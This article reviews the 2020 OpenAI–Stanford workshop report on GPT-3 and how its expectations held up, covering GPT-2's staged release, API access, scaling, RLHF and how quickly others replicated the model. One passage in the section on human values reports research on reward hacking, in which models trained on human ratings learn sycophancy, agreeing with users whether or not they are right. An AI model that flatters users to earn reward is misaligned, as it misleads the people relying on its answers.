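# The 2020 OpenAI–Stanford workshop report on GPT-3: what it said and how it has held up

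## What led to the workshop, and what kind of document came out of it?

On 14 October 2020, researchers met to discuss GPT-3, a text-generating program that the AI developer OpenAI had introduced earlier that year. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021), published the following February, is a short summary of the discussion. It records what a mixed group of specialists expected from such programs two years before ChatGPT brought them to the public.

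GPT-3 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of text. Given an opening, it can write a whole article by repeatedly predicting what comes next and adding that to the text. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve the predictions. Most of the argument about releasing these models arises because anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it by training it further, and the developer has no way to take the model back.

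OpenAI trained its previous model, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI* (Lynch, 2021) puts its training text at 570 gigabytes, a commonly repeated figure that is slightly off. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), 570 gigabytes is the size of the filtered web crawl alone, which supplied 60% of the training examples; the rest came from books, Wikipedia and a second web collection. That paper's title refers to few-shot learning, the ability that drew most attention. A user places some examples of a task in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments, and the model continues the pattern with no change to its weights.

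### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but, against the custom of the field, did not release the full model. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing, and abusive or faked posts on social media. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the post gave the number as 117 million), and withheld the training code and the dataset. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure it was right. It knew that other laboratories could build the same thing, but wanted to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion.

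The term "staged release" appeared three months later, in May, when OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter version and described a plan to release the family gradually, studying the effects after each step. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release in general as a method in which the developer uses the time between stages to watch for malicious use and research possible harms. MIT Technology Review treated the May plan as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. The original announcement supports that reading, since it gave no schedule for the larger models and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. Later company accounts obscure this change. OpenAI (2024), in a comment to a US government agency, wrote as though it had chosen staged release from the outset.

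OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full 1.5-billion-parameter version in November, nine months after the announcement. During those months, it gave four research institutions access to the larger models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported what these partners and OpenAI's own staff had learned.

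Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain studied whether people believe what GPT-2 writes. For their last round, OpenAI generated 300 news stories with each of the three larger GPT-2 models, all starting from the first sentence of a New York Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. Software removed stray advertisements, but nobody picked out the best samples. About 200 people per model each rated one story for believability, accuracy and clarity, and Kreps and McCain turned the ratings into a credibility score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain presumed it would be with a bigger sample. Some respondents suspected fake news, but none indicated that they thought the author was not human.

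OpenAI took the small final step as a reason to publish the full model. That reasoning works only because the 774-million-parameter model was already public. The step up to that model was more than three times as large, and the study that measured it dates from October, two months after OpenAI had put the weights online. In an earlier round with hand-picked samples, 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real Times articles. In the August 2019 update that announced the release of the 774-million version, OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

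A second partner, the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism, tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to their purposes. Its researchers collected white supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist writings and Marxist-Leninist works, and fine-tuned, or further trained, a copy of GPT-2 on each set. They had each copy complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world, then compared the results by keyword and topic. The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary and themes of their sources, with occasional lapses. Grover, a detector that other researchers had built, missed most of this text in a small trial, although it almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. So anyone with the model's weights could make a propaganda generator, but the experiment did not test whether the propaganda would persuade anybody.

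OpenAI's own detector did better, recognising text from the full GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI measured this on a test set in which half the texts were machine-written, and false alarms are a bigger problem when the share is smaller. If one post in a hundred on a website came from GPT-2, and the detector erred 5% of the time in both directions, it would flag about five human posts for every machine-written one it caught. OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy, and recommended pairing detection with human judgment and other signals, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

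Throughout the nine months, OpenAI also monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Its staff found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no sign that they were writing the code to do it. In its post on the final release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It was right to hedge, because this kind of monitoring can pick up hobbyists and small-time spammers, but Solaiman and colleagues considered state-sponsored groups the most likely to have the means and the motive, and they conceded that such groups are very hard to observe.

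By then, OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, meaning they had trained their own model to match it. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded the research collective EleutherAI, planned to publish his but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable, because motivated people could reproduce the results anyway.

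Many researchers had objected to the secrecy from the first day. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, was among those who called it an irresponsible publicity stunt. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the academic reaction as largely negative but was himself undecided about withholding the model. He estimated that renting the hardware to make a copy would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford this, while a small laboratory that wanted to study defences might not. But a delay of a couple of months would give people time to prepare, much as security researchers warn of a software flaw before they publish the details.

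Hugh Zhang argued for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He separated technologies that destroy, such as chemical weapons, from those that deceive, and argued that the second kind loses its force once the public knows about it. Photoshop, for example, does limited damage because everyone knows that photographs can be faked. Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) that the danger lay in volume. A program that writes endless varied comments can fake a public consensus, and a reader who knows that such programs exist still cannot tell which comments are genuine. Zelikman's argument seems better on this specific point, since general suspicion is of little use for sorting one short comment from another. In practice, though, they disagreed only over months of delay. Zhang would have accepted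 a short delay with a fixed end date, and Zelikman expected a copy to appear online within months whatever OpenAI did. Whether such a delay was worthwhile stayed in dispute long afterwards.

### GPT-3 behind an API

OpenAI released GPT-3 differently. On 11 June 2020 it opened an API that let approved customers send text over the internet and receive the model's continuation, while OpenAI kept the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations other than big companies could have used the weights, so a hosted service would reach more people. And OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the model, which it could not do once the weights were public.

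Only the point about misuse concerns safety, and it follows directly from the experience with GPT-2. OpenAI promised to end access for harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). Before a customer's product could go live, OpenAI reviewed how open-ended it was, how risky it was, and who would use it. Seven months earlier, Solaiman and colleagues had warned that somebody would eventually build a public API for mass-producing text. They called this a substantial threat because easy tools let unskilled people do harm. OpenAI went on to build such an API itself, but controlled who could use it.

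That meant OpenAI decided which researchers could use GPT-3, as well as keeping out spammers. By September 2020 tens of thousands of people had applied to its academic access programme. OpenAI was starting with what it called a very limited number and giving priority to work on fairness and representation. Sceptical researchers had only needed to wait for the next stage of GPT-2's release, but OpenAI made no promise that it would ever release GPT-3's weights.

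On 22 September, three weeks before the workshop, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 for its own products. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before. OpenAI (2020) stated that the deal would not affect customers of the API, so outsiders could still use GPT-3, but a Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that the licence gave the company unique access to the code behind the model. GeekWire relayed criticism that the deal conflicted with OpenAI's founding promise to benefit humanity.

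### The workshop and its report

The people who met on 14 October came from OpenAI, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and other universities. Their fields included computer science, linguistics, philosophy, political science, communications and cyber policy. Accounts differ slightly on who hosted the meeting. Lynch, writing for the Stanford institute, says the institute convened it, while BigDATAwire's *AI Experts Discuss Implications of GPT-3* (2021) says OpenAI led it in partnership with Stanford. The discussion centred on what large language models can and cannot do, and how their widespread use affects society.

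The meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule makes it easier to speak candidly, especially for employees discussing their own company's product. It also makes the opinions in the summary harder to evaluate, because readers can't tell whether a view of GPT-3 came from a linguist with no stake in it or from someone who helped build it.

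The title page lists Alex Tamkin of Stanford, Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Jack Clark of the AI Index (a Stanford project that tracks progress in the field) and Deep Ganguli of both Stanford and the AI Index. These affiliations understate OpenAI's part, because Clark had worked there until shortly before publication and is a co-author of the GPT-3 paper. Brundage and Clark are also both named on OpenAI's GPT-2 announcements and the 2019 report on the staged release. So two of the four authors had helped to make or defend the kind of release decisions that the participants were discussing. This is not evidence that they slanted the summary, which includes criticism of OpenAI's control over access. But the authors chose what to include, and people outside the meeting have no transcript to check the summary against.

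The other accounts don't provide an independent check either. Tamkin and Ganguli are credited as contributors to Lynch's article, and BigDATAwire worked from the published summary, so all three rely on the same few people's account of one conversation.

Tamkin and colleagues took no votes, so when they write that "several participants" held a view, they could mean three people or ten, from one employer or many. They also supplied no reference list, so readers have no sources to check for factual claims made in the discussion. The report is good evidence of which ideas informed people were voicing in October 2020 and which of those met with disagreement, but it is poor evidence of how common any view was, even among participants, and no evidence of what AI researchers in general believed.

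The report closes with ten questions for future research. Some are technical, such as why models improve so steadily as they grow and where that improvement might stop. Others concern who should get access, how to steer models towards human values, and whether misusing a language model would be cheaper than doing the same harm by other means. Later events can answer these questions. The report's testable predictions appear elsewhere, scattered through the discussion.

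Tamkin and colleagues mention GPT-2 only as a comparison for GPT-3. They do not assess whether GPT-2's staged release worked, although two of them had taken part in it. OpenAI assessed the release itself in the 2019 report and in its 2024 comment to the US government, where it wrote that seeing no significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full weights.

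## What did participants think GPT-3 could and could not do, and were they right?

### Scale

GPT-3 works in much the same way as GPT-2, and participants found it remarkable that merely enlarging the model and its training data had produced new abilities. Few-shot learning was the clearest case. Lynch notes that GPT-3 could translate English into French after a few examples, which GPT-2 mostly could not do. One participant said the growth in ability "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics", and Tamkin and colleagues report that several expected it to continue in models much larger than GPT-3.

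The comparison had a basis in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), which had shown that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as developers add parameters, data and computation. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is a penalty that grows as the probability it gave to the actual next token shrinks. The scaling law in the GPT-3 paper implies that ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 10%, so each further 10% reduction takes ten times as much computation as the last. Researchers can use the law to predict how well a model will guess text if developers keep training in the same way, but not which tasks the model will be able to do.

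For years outsiders could not check this curve against the leading models, because companies kept their models' losses secret. In November 2026 *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on a sample of OpenAI's own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

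Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If methods don't change, a scaling law predicts that the decline will slow, even if computation keeps multiplying at a constant rate. So OpenAI either found better methods or suddenly used far more computation, unless the measurement is flawed, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is flawed, but points out that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

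Mowshowitz also points to the long flat stretch before the acceleration. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and had nearly the same loss, yet it was much more capable. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from what it did after the initial training on text.

Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, replied to Pachocki in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that set new performance records, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credited this to rapid algorithmic progress and argued that training computation is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do. Algorithmic progress means reaching the same ability with less computation,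 as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. Much of this progress may come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model design. Their largest runs used roughly 30,000 times less computation than GPT-3, so the proportions could be quite different in a leading laboratory.

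Another part is due to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models on an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss of 0.876, scores only 137.

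The optimists were right that models would keep getting stronger. On Epoch AI's own version of that index, the best score was about 145 in March 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026. The physics comparison has held up less well, because it suggests that size alone would produce the improvement. Tamkin and colleagues did leave room for doubt by asking, in their closing questions, whether scale would bring strong reasoning or whether "different techniques" would be necessary. Developers adopted different techniques, so nobody knows how far scale alone would have gone. GPT-4.5 is perhaps the closest test of scale alone, and its extra size improved it less than reinforcement learning improved o3.

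### Understanding

Participants disagreed about whether GPT-3 understood language, partly because they defined understanding differently. Some thought it required intentions, or the ability to respond to requests in the real world. Others only required that a system not be confused by inputs that no person would find confusing, but they thought GPT-3 failed even this weaker test. In their view, getting things "mostly right" was not enough if the model failed on rare but important cases.

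A third group focused on cause and effect, and some of them argued that a language model was bound to rely on coincidental patterns in its training text. One participant replied that a model with enough text would come across "natural experiments", the accidental comparisons that let economists work out causes without running a trial. Some participants resisted any yes-or-no answer about understanding, since children come to understand things by degrees. Others thought understanding hardly mattered for performance, because a person who spoke no French had won the French Scrabble championship.

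The two published accounts differ on how impressed participants were. Lynch writes that they agreed GPT-3 was "edging closer" to general intelligence. Tamkin and colleagues attribute a similar view to just one speaker, who called GPT-3 "completely alien" and said it was the first system for which it wasn't dumb to ask about general intelligence. Tamkin and colleagues' summary is longer and safer to rely on here.

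Tamkin and colleagues also refer readers to a critical paper from a few months after the workshop, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021). It describes a language model as stitching together sequences of words according to how likely they are, without reference to what they mean. On this view, the meaning comes from readers, who cannot help imagining a mind behind fluent text. Test scores cannot refute a claim about where meaning comes from, but researchers can test a related prediction: if models only imitate the form of language, they should fail where form is a poor guide to the answer.

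*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the robustness test that some participants had in mind. The Google researchers wrote 544 easy questions in families of four close variants. One question shows some coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, with the best reaching 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the best model as GPT-6.2 Astra.

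These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. This is less of a problem here, since the workshop participants were asking about the odd inputs that cause models to fail. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helped much less on pictures than on text.

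With text alone, the gap between people and models has narrowed or closed. Ordinary people once beat every model on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles, but its makers have now crossed out that claim on their website. They put the human score at 83.7%, which is a rough benchmark because only nine people took the test. The best models in late 2026 therefore come close to meeting the robustness criterion for text but fall short of it for images.

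The dispute about causes is harder to settle, because only two of the 136 families in Kelly and colleagues' test concern causal reasoning. The Scrabble argument has done better as a prediction, since models went on to do difficult work while the debate over understanding stayed open. Kelly and colleagues contrast models' mistakes on their test with a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest and with computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. But the analogy is limited, because a Scrabble player can do well in French without knowing what the words mean, while someone who relies on a model for an important task will care a great deal whether it fails on an unusual case.

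### Images and other data

Participants largely agreed that models trained on images, sound and other data as well as text would become more common and more capable. OpenAI confirmed this within three months by releasing DALL-E, a version of GPT-3 that draws pictures from descriptions. Some expected the main benefit to be faster learning, because different kinds of data would reinforce each other. Others doubted that any one kind of data was essential, since people differ in which senses they have.

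Today's leading models accept images but often misread them. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 21 visual abilities, eight models all failed the same 461 of 2,876 items in each of three runs. GPT-6 Astra, tested later, ranked first outright in 11 abilities but trailed another model at perceiving colour. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles. The model misread something visible in 53% of them, failed to infer something not shown in 41%, and failed at abstract reasoning in 5%. These results fit the view that no single sense is essential, since the models reason well despite often misreading images. They give little support to the hope, which Lynch also records, that models would need a body and an environment to learn about cause and effect.

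### Human values and bias

One participant complained that some language models treat all symbols equally, while people care much more about a wrong age than a misplaced preposition. The models do this because developers calculate loss in a way that gives every token the same weight. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then average the results over the text.

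Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She died at 66 in France", and two models differ only in how well they predict "66" and "in".

| Correct next word | Model A: probability | Model A: loss | Model B: probability | Model B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 5% | 3.00 | 80% | 0.22 |
| in | 80% | 0.22 | 5% | 3.00 |
| Total | | 3.22 | | 3.22 |

Model A will usually get the woman's age wrong, and Model B will usually get the preposition wrong. Their losses are equal, so training does not favor Model B. The size of the mistake doesn't matter either, because the loss depends only on the probability given to the correct word. If two models give the correct age the same probability, their losses are the same even if one favors 65 and the other favors 12.

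Reinforcement learning with human feedback, the technique that did most to address this complaint, appears elsewhere in the workshop summary as one of nine possible remedies for bias. GPT-3 exhibited racial, gender and religious bias, and participants could not agree on a universal definition of fixing it, because appropriate language depends so much on context. Their other suggestions included changing the training data, filtering the output with a second model, and testing more widely for bias before release. They thought none of these would solve the problem completely. A filter that blocks slurs, for instance, can also silence the groups that have reclaimed those words. Some participants wanted developers to avoid certain uses altogether, and the summary gives a suicide hotline as an example of a use that is hard to make safe.

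OpenAI applied human feedback to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Because the score applies to a whole answer, a false age can now lower it more than a clumsy preposition does, provided the contractors notice such errors when ranking.

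The contractors preferred the full-size InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should contain only what is in the source, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. But they did not significantly improve on GPT-3 in two standard tests of bias, the problem for which the workshop had listed this remedy.

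Participants had also asked who the human labellers are and who should choose them, an objection that better results do not answer. Some said that companies like OpenAI lack the standing to decide such matters for society. OpenAI ended up choosing the labellers itself. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, according to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), and selected them with a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the method had fitted GPT-3 to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly these contractors and OpenAI's researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. Contractors who had produced none of the training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, but OpenAI had recruited both groups.

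Later work has found a problem that a fairer choice of labellers might not solve. People tend to rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how the reward model learns this preference, and how the language model then earns high scores by agreeing with users whether or not they are right. Researchers call this sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised case in which the reward model has unlimited data, and traces the fault to the preferences themselves. If the same is true of real systems, collecting more ratings of the same kind will not remove it. The paper proposes a mathematical correction to the reward, and presents its result as support for supervision by written rules or by other models. But somebody has to write the rules, so the workshop's question about who decides would remain.

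### Work

On the economy, participants mostly asked questions. They noted that some jobs involving text are enjoyable and others, such as content moderation, can be traumatic, and they wondered which ones language models should take over. One participant thought leaving that decision to companies would turn out badly. Another suggested that giving many sectors of society access to GPT-3 through the API could provide an early signal of the changes to come.

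Three of the summary's four authors, Tamkin, Clark and Ganguli, went on to work at Anthropic, where they helped to test that idea in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025). The study used software to match more than four million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. Software development and writing accounted for nearly half of the use. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. The study classed 57% of the use as helping a person with a task and 43% as doing the task for them.

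Those conversations came from Anthropic's chat service. When the company examined business use through its API later in 2025, it classed 77% of that use as automation, so the participant's suggestion to look there was a useful one. Usage data shows which tasks people give to a model well before official statistics could. It cannot show whether anyone used the answers or whether an employer then hired fewer people. It also covers only one company's customers, and that company decides what to publish.

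## Was GPT-3 reproduced within six to nine months, and did release norms form in that time?

Tamkin and colleagues record a suggestion at the workshop that developers "may only have a six- to nine-month advantage" before others could reproduce their results. Some participants added that copying GPT-3 would keep getting easier as technology improved. Most therefore agreed that the few organisations with very large models should use that time to set norms for later developers.

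The summary does not say when the six to nine months began. If they began when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, they had run out by the time the summary appeared in February 2021. If they began at the workshop in October 2020, they ended between April and July 2021. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, attributed to OpenAI a similar estimate of "at best a ~6 month lead time". The workshop's figure may have come from OpenAI's staff, but the workshop was held under the Chatham House Rule, so the speaker is not identified.

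### How long the lead lasted

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, covers how GPT-3's abilities spread to other developers. Cottier looked for "GPT-3-like" models, which he defined as dense models (ones that use all their parameters on every token) that predict text and took at least 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23.

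The forecast was accurate if it only required one rival to have an equally good model. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, finished training a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. But DeepMind did not publish its results until December 2021, so for a year outsiders could not know that OpenAI had lost its lead. Cottier estimates that OpenAI had delayed its own paper by about four months, in which case its lead over DeepMind would have been about eleven months.

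Other publicly known GPT-3-like models began to appear in May 2021, about 12 months after the GPT-3 paper. The first was HyperCLOVA, a Korean-language model from the internet company Naver, although Cottier was only 50% confident that it matched GPT-3. More followed from Chinese and American technology companies and from AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up. These developers were not trying to copy GPT-3 exactly, and they did not make the models' weights widely available.

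Meta was the first to attempt a replication and succeed. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, May 2022) presented OPT-175B about 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. The model has as many parameters as GPT-3 and roughly matched it on 10 of 16 standard tasks when given no examples. Cottier counts a model as a replication if it has the same design and its scores differ by no more than 2%. OPT-175B only just qualified, at about 2% worse on average. In July 2022 BigScience, an open collaboration started by the AI company Hugging Face, released BLOOM, a model of about the same size whose weights anyone could download.

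Gopher is the fairest test of the six-to-nine-month estimate, because participants were talking about when others would be able to match GPT-3. But their argument for urgency depended on how long only a few organizations would have very large models, and that period lasted longer than they feared. Developers had about a year before several companies owned such models, and about two years before outsiders could get the weights of one.

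The main obstacle was the cost of computation. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% confidence range of $5 million to $33 million, and that the final run for Meta's OPT-175B cost $1.7 million. Including failed runs and preliminary experiments, the estimates rise to about $49 million and $6 million. Meta spent less mainly because it used a newer Nvidia chip that can be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Free software for splitting a model across many chips also made the work easier.

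Expertise was the next obstacle. Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 chips, and hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. When the loss shot up, they had to return to an earlier saved copy and continue with smaller adjustments to the weights. Cottier estimated that a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more. Ideas and data were much less of a problem, because OpenAI had published most of its method and the raw text would have cost only about $660,000 to collect.

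DeepMind and Google already had the chips and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier thinks they were slower than OpenAI because they had not seen how useful such a model would be, or how predictably it would improve with size. He ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that most sped up its imitators. He estimates that if OpenAI had not published its work, nobody else would have made the same discovery for about six months, with a range of one to 18 months. OpenAI's paper thus helped its strongest rivals catch up, but the cost of training held back weaker ones.

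### A cheaper way to match GPT-3

Participants were right that replication would become easier, and better hardware was only part of the reason. In March 2022 DeepMind published a new scaling law along with a model called Chinchilla. It predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in its training text, D:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 6ND operations for N parameters and D tokens.

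Cottier used the law to find the cheapest model that would have the same predicted loss as GPT-3.

| | GPT-3 | Cheapest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 175 billion | 15 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.17 trillion |
| Penalty for too few parameters | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Penalty for too little text | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Operations (6ND) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.05 × 10^23 |

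GPT-3 was trained on too little text for its size, so limited data added about four times as much to its loss as limited parameters did. The cheaper model has less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters, which raises the loss by 0.08, but it trains on almost four times as much text, which lowers the loss by the same amount. Training it therefore takes a third of the computation GPT-3 needed. Cottier put the cost of training the cheaper model at a little under $1 million on rented machines. It would also need about a twelfth of the computation to generate each token.

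This estimate is for matching GPT-3 overall, not on every task. DeepMind's new scaling law came too late to affect the first replication, Meta's OPT-175B. Meta needed about 11 weeks for the model and published it in May, so it had already chosen the older approach when DeepMind's paper appeared.

### EleutherAI's attempt

The EleutherAI collective formed in July 2020, and its first goal was a public replication of GPT-3 (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022). Most early members were programmers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. In early 2021 VentureBeat reported that the founders hoped to release a model similar to GPT-3 "as soon as August", which would have been 15 months after the GPT-3 paper. They had been using chips that Google lent to researchers, but had calculated that training the model on them would take more than two years. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also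 rented out computers, offered its hardware without charge and asked only for a public model that its customers could use.

EleutherAI released two small GPT-Neo models in March 2021, the larger with 2.7 billion parameters. GPT-J followed in June with 6 billion and did about as well as the GPT-3 version closest in size. The largest, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022 with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's. Black, Biderman and colleagues believed it was the largest dense language model that anyone could download at the time (*GPT-NeoX-20B*, 2022).

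EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters largely because it could not get enough chips. By July 2021, according to EleutherAI, its code could handle a model of 175 billion parameters, but a global shortage had delayed the hardware. It eventually trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 chips, about a tenth of what Meta used for OPT-175B. Cottier estimates that this took 9.3 × 10^22 operations. By his own figures that is about a third of GPT-3's total, though he describes it as roughly three times the total. Applying the 6ND rule to the training length that Black and colleagues report gives a lower estimate, about 5.7 × 10^22. Both estimates are below the 10^23 operations in Cottier's definition.

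EleutherAI did not try again, partly by choice. After the release, Leahy left to run the safety company Conjecture, and other members took jobs at OpenAI and the image-generation company Stability AI. By the end of 2022 other groups had released models as large as GPT-3, and EleutherAI felt free to study such models instead of building them. It is now a non-profit institute with 15 staff, and it lists among its current projects safeguards that still work after someone trains an open-weight model further.

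EleutherAI had argued for release mainly on safety grounds. It wrote that some dangers of future models might only show up in large ones, and that researchers could not study how a model works inside without its weights. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so the group considered a model of that size fairly safe to study. It would not have released a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Black and colleagues added that the companies withholding their models never proposed to stop using them, and that governments and large companies were far more likely than individuals to do large-scale harm.

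EleutherAI also thought that secrecy was futile. It believed that more than 99% of the damage was done when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, because the only secret was that such a model was possible. It also reasoned that almost anyone could build one if volunteers with donated hardware could.

Cottier's findings support the first half of this argument, since publicity about GPT-3 did more than anything else to bring DeepMind and Google into the race. The second half was wrong for at least two years. The volunteers failed to build a model of GPT-3's size, and Cottier was 85% confident that no academic group, very small company or independent group had done so alone by 2022. Withholding the weights therefore kept GPT-3's abilities from small groups for a time, except through services that the developers controlled, but not from the governments and large companies that worried Black and colleagues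 most.

The research case has held up better. EleutherAI offered copies of GPT-NeoX-20B saved at different points in its training so that others could study how a model learns, but at first received no serious requests. In December 2022 it released Pythia, a set of smaller models designed for such studies, and two papers cited them within a week.

### Did developers agree on norms?

OpenAI widened access to GPT-3 in November 2021, 18 months after the paper, by ending the waiting list for its API (OpenAI, 2021). Developers in supported countries could now sign up and start at once. OpenAI credited better safeguards, including a free content filter and monitoring for misuse. Three months earlier, AI21 Labs had opened its own model of similar size to anyone who signed up, so competition may also have played a part.

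Meta released OPT in May 2022. Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, but Meta gave the full model only to researchers who applied from universities, governments, civil society or industrial laboratories. Zhang and colleagues argued that the whole research community should define harm and bias, and that it needed models to study in order to do so. This is close to the opposite of the workshop's plan, in which the first developers would set norms for the rest.

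Two weeks later Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, wrote that the community "currently lacks norms on release". EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience favoured broad access, OpenAI offered only an API, and Google and DeepMind published papers about their largest models but did not release them. Liang and colleagues work at Stanford, and they thank the workshop summary's four authors for feedback. They were therefore well placed to know of any agreement on release norms, and 19 months after the workshop they were still calling for one.

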